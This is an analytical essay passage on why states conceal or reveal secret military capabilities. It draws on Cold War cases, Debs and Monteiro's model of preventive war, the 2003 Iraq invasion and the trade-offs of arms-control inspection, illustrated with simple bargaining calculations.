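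### Deterrence by reputation

A government that others already consider formidable may not need to disclose anything specific. Holmes draws here on the strategist Edward Luttwak, who argued that navies influence peacetime politics through the impression they make. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked more powerful than American ships, which kept better missiles out of sight inside the hull.

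A reputation for having secret weapons could work in the same way. In the example at the start of this section, the rival holds back if its belief q is above one half and it is sure the holder will fight, whether that belief comes from a briefing or from a general sense that the holder always has something in reserve. But that reputation would deter just as well if the holder had never built the weapon. The weapon adds to deterrence only if it changes what the rival believes, and impressions can favour the weaker side, as with Luttwak's warships.

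### If deterrence fails

A hidden capability may still limit the damage once a war has begun. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, described a policy that allows for both purposes: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Whether to reveal a given weapon depends on how much disclosure lowers the risk of attack and how much it weakens the weapon. Suppose a rival unaware of the weapon has a 30% chance of attacking, and the weapon would limit the damage to 40 instead of 100. Expected damage is then 0.3 × 40 = 12. If disclosure lets the rival partly counter the weapon, so that an attack would do damage of 70, revealing it reduces expected damage only if the risk of attack falls below about 17%.

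This calculation probably overstates the value of concealment, because armed forces cannot easily practise with a weapon that few of their members know about. Holmes warns that such a weapon may underperform in battle or not work at all. Green and Long report that even in classified American war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and must trust that the weapons, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

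## When states have concealed and when they have revealed

Robert Work's rule is to reveal for deterrence and conceal for war, but a government still has to decide which weapons to reveal and which to conceal. Green and Long take up that question in *Conceal or Reveal?*. They think most scholars had underestimated a state's reasons to show a rival a capability that depends on secrecy, by overlooking long periods of rivalry in which nobody is fighting or about to fight.

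In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast from the journal *International Security*, Long said that a state in a major war simply uses the capabilities it has. Long shares Lindsey's worry, though, that in a crisis the rival may back down, fix its weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

The weapon from the earlier examples raises its holder's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8. A state that revealed it in a crisis might win 0.7 of the stakes, leaving its rival with 0.3. But once the rival has a countermeasure, it can expect 0.4 from war, so it has reason to reopen the dispute. Long expects disclosure to achieve more in peacetime, when it can influence a rival's decisions about what forces to build, and those decisions take years to reverse.

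### Uniqueness and the rival's response

In the theory, a state reveals a capability more readily if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would be slow to respond. Losing a capability that has no substitute hurts most. The rival's speed depends partly on what it needs to fix and partly on how well its bureaucracy copes with change. A software flaw may take a few lines of code to fix, while a noisy submarine fleet may take many years to replace.

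A simple calculation shows how the two considerations combine. Let c be the probability that the rival finds a countermeasure after disclosure, and let s be the share of the resulting loss that the holder's other capabilities can make up. With the weapon above, disclosure lowers the holder's chance of winning a later war by

0.3 × c × (1 − s)

on average. The table sets c at 0.9 for a rival that can respond easily and 0.2 for one that cannot. It sets s at 0 for a unique capability and 0.8 for a replaceable one.

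| Capability | Rival's response | Prediction | Average loss in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Easy | Conceal | 0.27 |
| Unique | Slow or poor | Either, depending on how long the holder expects its lead to last | 0.06 |
| Replaceable | Easy | Either, depending on whether the political gain is worth using the capability up | 0.05 |
| Replaceable | Slow or poor | Reveal | 0.01 |

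Long calls the two middle combinations "more mixed", and the theory gives the least guidance for them. He and Green think other variables matter besides their two.

### Soviet missile submarines

In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. This gave it warning of Soviet preparations for major war that it could not easily get in other ways. American leaders kept the capability secret because they feared that the Soviets would build quieter submarines if they found out. This is the main case study for the theory that governments conceal capabilities that are unique and easy to counter.

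The United States kept its ability to track Soviet submarines secret, but the Soviets learned of it through John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. Walker began selling codes and documents to Moscow in the late 1960s, and his spy ring operated until 1985. According to Long, the Soviets changed their submarine programme radically once they learned how exposed they were. They built longer-range missiles, which let submarines stay near the Soviet coast under the protection of other forces. The United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

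By the 1980s American officials were speaking much more openly about hunting Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. Long told International Security that the navy had become confident the Soviets could not build truly quiet submarines, whatever they learned. A former policymaker told him and Green that the aim was to show the Soviets a "mountain" of American industrial and military power too high to climb. Long thinks the effort was fairly effective.

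The exposure in this case is well established, but its effects are less certain. Holmes points out that longer-range missiles also let the Soviets act on an old preference for defence, so they might have pulled their submarines back even without Walker. Cote, in *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, calls 1960–1980 the "Happy Time" and 1980–1990 a period of "acoustic parity". Those descriptions are hard to reconcile with heavy losses from Walker's spying before 1980, or with American confidence afterwards that the Soviets could not catch up. Perhaps only the newest Soviet submarines had become quiet. The admirals who testified also had budgets to defend, so they had reason to advertise success whatever its effect in Moscow.

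### An alleged jamming programme and a lost airliner

CANOPY WING was an electronic warfare programme that the United States allegedly developed in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long describe it as potentially very valuable in a war but dependent on weaknesses that the Soviets could have repaired fairly easily, so hiding it was an obvious choice. They add that the Soviets may have repaired the weaknesses in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

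This account comes from East German intelligence sources, and Green and Long call the programme "alleged". If the sources are right, Soviet allies had found out about CANOPY WING, so concealment failed. Otherwise, there may have been no such capability to conceal.

The American response to the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 is much better documented. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Moscow gave a false account. To disprove it, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages from the Soviet air defence forces, revealing that the United States could listen to them. But the United States had other ways to gather such intelligence, and to block the interception the Soviets would have had to change their procedures and encryption at great expense. Green and Long also expected the Soviet Air Defence Forces, which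 were powerful and set in their ways, to resist a major overhaul.

The episode fits the prediction that a state will reveal a replaceable capability when its rival responds slowly. But the political gain was embarrassing the Soviet Union, and the intercepts did little to make American forces look stronger. Green and Long say only that their explanation "may have been" the reason. In both this case and CANOPY WING, they already knew what the United States had done when they judged how unique the capability was and how fast the Soviets could respond. A stronger test would use what officials wrote about those two questions at the time.

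### Stealth aircraft

The United States revealed its stealth aircraft in stages, according to *Selective Disclosure* by Mahnken, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official. The shapes and materials of these aircraft make them hard to detect, especially by radar. The magazine Aviation Week reported on early research in June 1975. On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The F-117 attack aircraft entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 10 November 1988. Twelve days later it showed the larger B-2 bomber in public.

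For much of the 1980s, the Soviets knew that stealth existed but had few reliable details. Green and Long think the United States used deception to make reliable details harder to get. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which showed what Western technology the KGB was trying to steal. The Americans allegedly used it to plant false technical information where Soviet spies would look. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped to catch a Soviet air attaché who was after stealth secrets. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat and perhaps to focus their research, but it had no evidence that they had a system to counter stealth.

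The evidence for the deception is thin. Green and Long rely on a claim by one of the deception's chief architects at the CIA, who cited unclassified sources. A simpler explanation for the lack of a Soviet countermeasure is that the Soviets might have failed to develop one even with accurate information. According to Mahnken, a 1985 American intelligence estimate predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least a decade. Soviet sensors and data processing were poor, the air defence network was enormous and expensive to replace, and new systems took a long time to develop.

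Uniqueness and Soviet responsiveness may explain why the United States could accept the risks of revealing stealth, but domestic politics affected when it did so. Brown spoke during a presidential election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide easily. The Reagan administration had accused Carter's of using the secret for political gain, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to show the aircraft.

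### Revealing a weapon to make a rival spend

Green and Long treat a rival's response as a drawback of disclosure. Mahnken thinks provoking a response can be the purpose of disclosure, because a rival that spends heavily on defending itself has less money for forces that threaten others.

He distinguishes three ways of developing a weapon. Most programmes, like the B-1, are public from the start. Classified programmes, such as the F-117, delay a rival's response by denying it useful information. In selective disclosure, a state releases information or stages a demonstration to provoke a response. The weapon it discloses may be years from service, obsolete or a technical dead end.

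Before revealing a capability, Mahnken would ask how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how quickly and cheaply the rival can respond. He would also ask whether the state revealing it can soon move on to something better, because a state with several successors in development loses less when a rival catches up. Like Green and Long, he would keep secret anything that is quick and cheap to counter, such as codebreaking and electronic warfare.

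His examples of costly responses come from Soviet air defence. The Soviet Union built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft, but most of those aircraft never entered service. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, said in 1987 that the American ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had made Moscow invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air defence budget rose by 8% a year.

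In an article for War on the Rocks, Mahnken counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 among the successes of this approach. The timing only weakly supports this claim. The F-117 entered service in secret, so any Soviet spending to counter it before the unveiling in November 1988 was a response to Brown's announcement, leaks or spying. The Soviet Union broke up three years after the unveiling. It had also spent heavily on air defence since 1945, and might have continued anyway.

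Faking strength can provoke a response too, and it also risks a loss of credibility if the deception is discovered. In 1984 American officials reported that an interceptor had found and destroyed a ballistic missile warhead in a test, but did not mention that they had illuminated the target to make it easier to find. For the three earlier tests, they had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but it missed by too much for the plan to work. The Pentagon then ended the deception, partly because its discovery would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technical superiority.

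Mahnken does not judge whether his published sources are accurate, and he does not promise success. He also doubts that the Cold War approach would work the same way against China, whose economy can bear far more competition than the Soviet Union's could.

### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long say relatively little about what a state should do once a crisis has begun. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents a formal model of that situation. An aggressor wants to change the status quo, a defender wants to preserve it, and neither can see all of the other's military strength. A state can apply direct military pressure, for instance by sending aircraft carriers, or it can reveal a capability it has kept secret. The other side then revises its estimate of the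 military balance and decides whether to continue or back down. A state in the model has three reasons to reveal a secret capability.

A much stronger state may reveal a capability instead of using force. This makes sense when its rival behaves as if the balance were more favourable to the rival than it is, and it requires the rival to notice and understand the disclosure. In the model, a state that challenges the status quo has this reason to reveal. But in one of the model's illustrations, the United States, which would be defending the status quo, reveals a capability to counter a Chinese blockade of Taiwan.

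When the two sides are about equally strong, a defender may reveal a capability to restrain a rival that is taking large risks. The rival's leaders may feel that their position is worsening and that they have little to lose by gambling. In the Taiwan example, economic decline or a power struggle in Beijing might put China's leaders in that position. The United States could then reveal a hidden capability alongside a small deployment, hoping to make them reconsider without the provocation of a large deployment.

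This second result depends on leaders being reckless enough to start the crisis but calm enough to back down when the odds look worse. It draws on prospect theory, which holds that people accept larger risks to avoid losses. By the same logic, leaders who think the disclosure has put them further behind might take even larger risks.

A state may also try to compensate for setbacks in another war by revealing a capability. Russia's poor performance in Ukraine lowered Western estimates of its strength, so the model predicts that Moscow will be more inclined than Washington to reveal new weapons. But if states tend to reveal capabilities when they are struggling, rivals may take a disclosure as a sign of weakness, much as British newspapers took Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation.

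Long objects to revealing a capability in a crisis because the rival may back down only until it has a countermeasure, and this objection applies to all three reasons. Mahnken is also sceptical, because he thinks a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political motives that brought two states to the brink of war. Jensen and colleagues themselves warn that a badly handled disclosure could cause escalation. Their model shows when it makes sense for a state to reveal a capability, but it does not estimate how often doing so would prevent war.

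### Copying, practice and officials who do not know

In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog warned that technology may spread after a state discloses it. A countermeasure returns the holder's chance of winning to 0.5, but a rival's copy could push it below 0.5 if the holder is more vulnerable to the weapon than the rival is. A country that depends on shipping, for example, would be more vulnerable if both sides had better submarines.

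The two variables in Green and Long's theory can cover copying if it counts as part of the rival's response, but they leave out third countries. Testimony to Congress reaches every government, and another state might be able to copy or counter a capability that the Soviet Union could not.

Using a weapon in war can spread its technology more directly than announcing it. In 1999, when the F-117 had been in US service for more than fifteen years, Serbian forces shot one down and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia, which is said to have used them to improve its air defences.

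Holmes warns that armed forces cannot practise with a weapon too secret to show them. According to Mahnken, France had this problem with the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun it developed in great secrecy in the 1860s. Few soldiers had a chance to work out how best to use it, and it had little effect in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71.

Green and Long raised a related problem in 2017. The United States protects its most sensitive weapons through special access programmes, which only a short list of people may know about. A few "super-users" in the Pentagon can see all of its programmes but not necessarily those of the intelligence agencies, and many intelligence officials cannot see the Pentagon's. The few people who know about both are very senior and busy. Green and Long propose replacing the separate oversight committees with one that has its own full-time staff. This committee could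 judge how unique a capability is and how a rival would respond before deciding what to reveal.

Hiding a weapon from a state's own negotiators can affect the risk of war. If they do not know about it, they put the state's chance of winning at 0.5, as the rival does, and the two sides can agree on an ordinary settlement. The weapon then neither causes a war nor gets the state better terms. But if someone tells the head of government about the weapon during a crisis, the state's demands may suddenly rise for reasons the rival cannot see.

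### The secrets that are missing

Like the statistical studies of war, this record leaves out the best-kept secrets. The United States flew a stealthy surveillance aircraft called TACIT BLUE 135 times between 1982 and 1985 but did not acknowledge it until 1996, so a historian writing in 1995 would have left it out. LaMonica's *Invisible Stop Signs* (2021) ranks several weapons by how secret they were to study how secrecy affected deterrence, and such a ranking could also miss weapons that are still secret. Jensen and colleagues give "sampling bias" in the historical record as a reason for using a formal model.

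The historical record makes disclosure look more common than it is, because it includes the capabilities that states announced but may omit those they concealed. It also makes secrecy look less reliable than it is, because historians know about many concealed capabilities only through a spy, a defector or a crash. Green and Long's cases can show that states sometimes choose to reveal a clandestine capability, but not how often they do so.

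### Effects on the risk of war

These cases do not clearly show that any disclosure prevented a war or that any concealed capability caused one. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other in any of them, and nobody knows what they would have done if Washington had chosen differently. The cases provide better evidence about what rivals built and believed than about what made war more or less likely.

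East German spies stole many of NATO's military secrets. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*, this created respect in Moscow for NATO's growing conventional strength and helped persuade Soviet leaders that they could not win a technological competition with the West, though it did not reassure them about the alliance's intentions. In the bargaining model, a rival that believes it cannot win such a competition is less likely to refuse terms it should accept. The stolen documents may also have been more convincing than anything NATO could have announced, because the Soviets had no reason to think NATO wanted them to have the documents.

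Hidden capabilities could also frighten Soviet leaders. In the early 1980s the United States and its allies ran naval and air operations close to the Soviet Union, using concealment and deception to get past its early warning systems. They also had to offset the Soviets' ability to read American naval messages, which Walker's spying had greatly improved. The CIA (1997) concluded that these operations, the Reagan administration's tough stance and the Soviets' belief that the balance of power was shifting against them all contributed to Soviet fears of an American nuclear attack.

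## How suspicion of a secret programme can bring on an attack

A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a decisive weapon may attack to stop it, even if the suspicion is wrong. But the Soviet leaders who feared an American nuclear attack in the early 1980s did not strike first.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, offer a theory of how suspicion of a secret programme can lead to an attack. They treat a shift in power as a state's choice, whereas earlier theorists of preventive war had generally treated it as something that happens on its own, as when one economy outgrows another. A state pays for a new capability before receiving it, which gives its rival time to attack.

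### When the rival can see the programme

In their basic model, a state decides whether to pay for a military capability that will be ready in the next period. Its rival then either attacks, which stops the programme, or proposes a division of the prize. The state has no reason to arm if

δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ k.

The T stands for "target", the state that the rival may attack. The target can expect wT(1) from a war if it has the capability and wT(0) if it does not, and it gets the same amounts in peaceful bargaining. The capability would therefore gain it wT(1) − wT(0). The factor δ, between 0 and 1, discounts that gain because it comes later, and k is the cost of the programme.

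For the weapon in the earlier examples, the difference is 0.3, so if δ is 0.9 the gain is worth 0.27 today. The state would not start a programme that cost 0.3, but it would have a reason to start one that cost 0.1.

When the condition fails, a rival that would lose more from a war than from the shift in power tolerates the programme, and the state arms and gets better terms without a fight. A rival that would lose less from a war attacks as soon as it sees the programme. A state that expects this does not start a programme, since it would be paying for a weapon it would never get to use. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace holds whenever the rival can see the programme clearly, however large the shift in power would be.

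### When the programme can stay hidden

A state that hopes to avoid detection may try to finish a capability before its rival learns of it. Hiding the programme can prevent an attack if the rival never thinks to look for one. But a rival that knows the state is tempted to build in secret may attack without proof that it is doing so.

A simplified example shows when suspicion makes a strike worthwhile. Suppose a rival would lose 0.4 of the prize if the programme were finished, and 0.15 if it struck now. If the rival believes with probability q that the programme exists, it expects to lose 0.4q by waiting, so it does better to strike once q exceeds 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375. At a suspicion of 0.4 the rival attacks, and if that estimate is accurate, six in ten such strikes hit a state with no programme. If the rival would lose only 0.05 by striking, the threshold falls to 0.125.

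The illustration treats the rival's suspicion as fixed, but in the full model it depends on both sides' choices. If the state always armed, the rival would always strike, and arming would be pointless. If it never armed, the rival would never strike without evidence, so the state could then arm with little risk. Neither side can therefore be predictable. When the rival's intelligence finds nothing, its suspicion settles at 0.375, where striking and waiting are equally good for it, and it strikes some of the time.

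The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to the same numbers, with a programme that costs the state 0.1. "Mistaken" strikes are strikes on a state that was not arming.

| Chance of detecting a programme | Risk of war if a strike costs 0.15 | Share of strikes that are mistaken | Risk of war if a strike costs 0.05 | Share of strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 63% | 75% | 88% |
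| 25% | 70% | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 56% | 70% |
| 75% or more | 0% | – | 0% | – |

Better intelligence reduces both the risk of war and the share of mistakes, even if it is imperfect. If the chance of detection is 75%, a state that tries to arm has only a 25% chance of gaining 0.4. Its expected gain of 0.1 is no more than it would spend on arming, so it does not try.

When the cost of a strike falls, the state arms less often, but more of the rival's strikes hit states that have no programme. With a 50% chance of detection, the state arms about 55% of the time if a strike costs 0.15, but only 22% of the time if it costs 0.05. The rival still cannot stop striking on suspicion, because states would then go back to arming.

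In a longer version of the model, a strike prevents the target from arming for a set number of periods. If a strike prevents arming for ten years instead of two, the attacker gets more years of safety for the same losses, so making a strike more effective works like reducing those losses. This leads to Debs and Monteiro's surprising result that the more effective preventive war is, the more often it hits states that were not arming.

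The rival might also pay the state not to arm. William Spaniel, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Rochester, pointed out that the payment need only match what the state would gain from the programme, minus the cost of building it. In the illustration that is about 0.3, so a rival that can strike at a cost of 0.15 would rather strike. If the programme cost the state 0.3 instead of 0.1, a payment of 0.1 would be enough, and the rival would rather pay than strike. Debs and Monteiro also consider such payments, and find that such a bargain can fail even between very patient states, because an attack would remove the danger without any concessions.

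### Iraq, 2003

Debs and Monteiro test their theory on the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The George W. Bush administration justified the war largely by arguing that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq was not developing them, but few analysts realised this, even in countries that opposed the war.

Iraq secretly destroyed its WMD in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no formal written plan to revive the programmes, but concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to do so once international sanctions ended.

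A presidential commission later said the American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraqi WMD. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission thought the agencies had good reason to be suspicious, given Saddam's past behaviour, but were wrong to treat their suspicion as a presumption.

Debs and Monteiro argue that the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 made war with Iraq more likely in two ways. The attacks made American leaders less confident that intelligence would detect a threat in time, and they made an Iraqi bomb seem more dangerous, since Iraq might pass it to terrorists. American military superiority also made an invasion look easy. In a post about their argument, they use it to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could have done heavy damage to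 the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, and a North Korean bomb would have changed less because the United States already had few military options against the country.

They also see the war as an application of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty. By the rule in the illustration, attacking on a 1% suspicion makes sense only if the finished programme would do at least a hundred times as much harm as the attack.

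### Was uncertainty really the cause?

The political scientist David Lake had already disputed this kind of explanation in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), which traced the Iraq War to self-deluding beliefs in both Washington and Baghdad. In a 2013 reply to Debs and Monteiro on the blog The Duck of Minerva, he asked where the uncertainty had been, since everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing WMD.

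Debs and Monteiro answered that American officials were not certain that Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt. How certain the officials were matters little for the decision to strike, because suspicions of 0.4 and 0.9 both pass the threshold. It matters more for the explanation, because the model assumes that a rival's suspicion is right on average. The model can therefore account for a government that takes a calculated risk and turns out to be wrong, but not for one that becomes nearly certain without good grounds.

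Lake also objects that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but not of governing Iraq afterwards. Underestimating the cost of an attack is as dangerous as overestimating the programme. In the illustration, a government that thinks a strike costs 0.05 when it costs 0.15 will attack at a suspicion of 0.2, though it would do better to wait until suspicion passed 0.375.

Spaniel thinks that events just before the Iraq war rule out uncertainty as the cause. Once 100,000 American troops had gathered in Kuwait, Iraq began cooperating more with inspectors. Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, recalled that Iraqi officials became "almost frantic" in handing over material and finding people to interview. Spaniel argues that a government that wanted information would have paused to negotiate, but Washington went ahead with the invasion. Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports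 at the time were much more ambiguous than his memoirs. They also argued that proof of Iraq's innocence in March 2003 would not have shown that the United States could detect a programme started later.

Other critics doubt that WMD were the main motive. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides scholars into a "security school", which takes the fear of Iraqi weapons and terrorism seriously, and a "hegemony school", which sees that fear as a pretext for preserving and extending American dominance. The political scientist Ahsan Butt, for instance, argues that the United States wanted to restore its reputation for power after the 2001 attacks and chose Iraq because it was weak, isolated and unpopular. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, considered the weapons "at most a subsidiary motivator". George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, doubted that they were the principal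 cause.

The comparison with North Korea cannot settle this dispute, since a government seeking an easy demonstration of power would also have picked the weaker target. Officials' interest in better intelligence is more useful evidence, because a government considering war on uncertain grounds should want to know more. Tenet recalled that senior officials seemed uninterested in the details of Iraq's programmes. This is consistent with the programmes being a pretext, but also with Lake's view that officials had already made up their minds.

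Stieb suggests that the hegemony school may better explain why the United States chose Iraq, and the security school why it acted when it did. He notes that scholars still have only a fraction of the documents. Iraq is therefore a good example of a preventive attack on a programme that did not exist, but weaker evidence that uncertainty alone can cause one. Iraq was also not a great power. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could do a rival more harm than the shift in power it prevented, and in the model the rival would then tolerate the programme.

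### Proving that there is no programme

At Munfordville, the Confederates proved their strength by letting one officer count their guns, but a state accused of a secret programme has nothing comparable to show. An inspector who finds an empty building learns only that the programme is not there, and the state could still start one next year.

Suppose the rival puts the chance of a secret programme at 0.4, and an inspection would find an existing programme half the time. A clean inspection should then lower the rival's suspicion to 0.25. That is enough to prevent an attack if a strike costs 0.15, but not if it costs 0.05. At the lower cost, suspicion must fall below 0.125, which would take three clean inspections in all, each as good as the first and independent of the others. An inspection that the rival thinks would find only one programme in ten would barely help, lowering suspicion from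 0.4 to 0.375.

Iraq faced an extreme version of this problem. It had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected years later. American analysts therefore expected to find little evidence even if the programmes continued. Their agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing WMD, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption.

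Saddam may have been bluffing, which would explain why Iraq did not do more to clear itself. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted the world to believe he had more WMD capability than he did (PBS, 2004). Lake thinks he was trying to deter Iran and Iraq's restive Shia majority.

Sanctions gave Iraq another reason to withhold information about its weapons. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both further admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials, who kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully.

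Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam's main worry was his own survival. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Saddam lived in his palaces and the Special Security Office guarded him, but inspectors needed access to both to rule out hidden weapons, because the palaces were large enough to hold them and the office had concealed Iraq's programmes.

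Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. That pattern alone does not rule out a bluff, because a state pretending to have weapons might also block access to the places where it had once hidden them. Stronger evidence comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

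### The price of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman generalize this problem into a theory of what they call the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to deter a state from secretly arming, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race.

In the earlier illustration, a rival needs at least a 75% chance of detecting a programme to deter it. Suppose that any inspections with more than a 60% chance of detecting a programme would also expose the state's defences enough to make attacking it worthwhile. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. But if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, even if the temptation to cheat were enormous.

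Debs and Monteiro showed that a state's choice to arm leads to war only if its rival cannot see that choice. Coe and Vaynman add that a state can usually make the choice visible by letting inspectors in. Secrecy therefore leads to war only when the inspecting side cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees, which is a commitment problem.

Coe and Vaynman also reject Debs and Monteiro's claim that Iraq could not have "proved the negative". Permanent inspections of every possible site would have cost far less than the war, and the Iraq Survey Group established the facts despite an insurgency. But the group worked after Saddam had fallen, when inspections could no longer threaten his rule. Its success shows that inspectors could have learned the truth, but not that a government in Saddam's position would have let them. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened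 without the trade-off, which depends on WMD having been the real motive.

Great powers have faced this trade-off too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because its stocks had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because warships are large, take years to build and are easy for spies to count.

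During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the trade-off between verification and secrecy in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles were mobile, so satellites could not reliably track them. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders came to think that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength.

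Political change at home may also help states reach an agreement. In a later book, Vaynman argues that during periods such as a change of leadership, states that had expected to be deceived sometimes take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification.

A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Saddam had good reason not to after the CIA penetrated the UN teams.

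Inspections also have to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or hard to distinguish from civilian technology. Inspectors need access to a few large plants to verify a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, but they might have to search many military bases to verify a ban on turning that material into bombs. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, and AI programmes raise similar difficulties.

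## Ways in which secrecy can lower the risk of war

A rival may attack to stop a secret programme it suspects, so successful concealment removes that reason for war. Secrecy may also deter an attacker by leaving it unsure of the other side's capabilities, help one side choose terms the other will accept, or let leaders back down without the public noticing.

### A rival that sees no shift in power

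The weapon in the earlier examples, which raises its holder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, could cause the kind of large, rapid shift in power that Powell links to war.

Suppose a disputed territory is worth 1 in total and yields 0.1 each year, benefits lose 10% of their value for each year they are delayed, and each side loses 0.1 if they go to war. The rival can expect 0.4 from fighting now. If it learns that the holder will have the weapon next year, it can expect only 0.1 from then on, which is worth 0.09 today. Even if the holder gave it this year's entire yield of 0.1, the rival would have only 0.19, so it does better to attack.

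A rival that does not know about the weapon expects next year to be like this one. By the time it finds out, the weapon may be ready, and the rival would then gain only 0.1 by attacking. Secrecy therefore protects the weapon's holder during the period when a preventive attack would still benefit the rival.

That protection ends if the rival discovers the programme shortly before the weapon is ready. In that case, a slower, open change would have been safer. If the holder's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year for six years, the rival could expect 0.35 from next year on, worth 0.315 today. The holder could make up the difference by conceding 0.085 this year and a little less each year after that. The total shift would be the same as in a sudden jump, but the holder could not compensate its rival for that much at once. Early disclosure helps only if the holder also spreads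 out the deployment, because a rival with six years' warning of a sudden jump can still attack in the fifth year.

Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that this uncertainty favours peace. The paper concludes that earlier models predict too many wars, and finds some support for this in data on power shifts and interstate wars. But a rival cannot observe the capabilities of a well-hidden programme, so the result is most relevant to gradual, partly visible build-ups.

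Concealment also means that the rival keeps bargaining on its old estimate of the odds. The rival will concede at most 0.6, while the state with the secret capability could expect 0.7 from war, so peace depends on that state choosing not to press its advantage. If it expects the secret to leak, it may be tempted to use the weapon while it still works. *Peaceful Uncertainty* suggests that such windows of opportunity are less dangerous than earlier theories implied, though not harmless.

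### Ambiguity that deters

A state can also let others suspect that it is armed while refusing to show whether it is. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that starts without advanced weapons and faces a big power that has them. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power decides whether to attack.

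The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always attacks, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces. There is also a slight chance that the small power is "crazy" in the model's terms, meaning, for example, that it might share its weapons with terrorists.

If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists attack any small power without weapons, so every small power tries to arm. When opportunists cannot tell which small powers are armed, the unarmed ones have some protection. Weapons are also worth less to a small power, because weapons that nobody can see do not deter attack and are useful only if war comes. Some small powers therefore do not arm.

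In the model, an armed small power stays silent and leaves the big power unsure whether it has weapons, because the big power would take a display of them as a sign that the small power was crazy, and might attack. A North Korean vice minister gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for ambiguity, saying that if they reported that his country had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us."

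Whether the big power gains from ambiguity depends on how much the programme costs the small power:

- **High cost.** The small power would not arm even under full openness, so the big power has nothing to gain by tolerating doubt.
- **Intermediate cost.** Doubt reduces arming enough that doves, hawks and opportunists all prefer it to openness.
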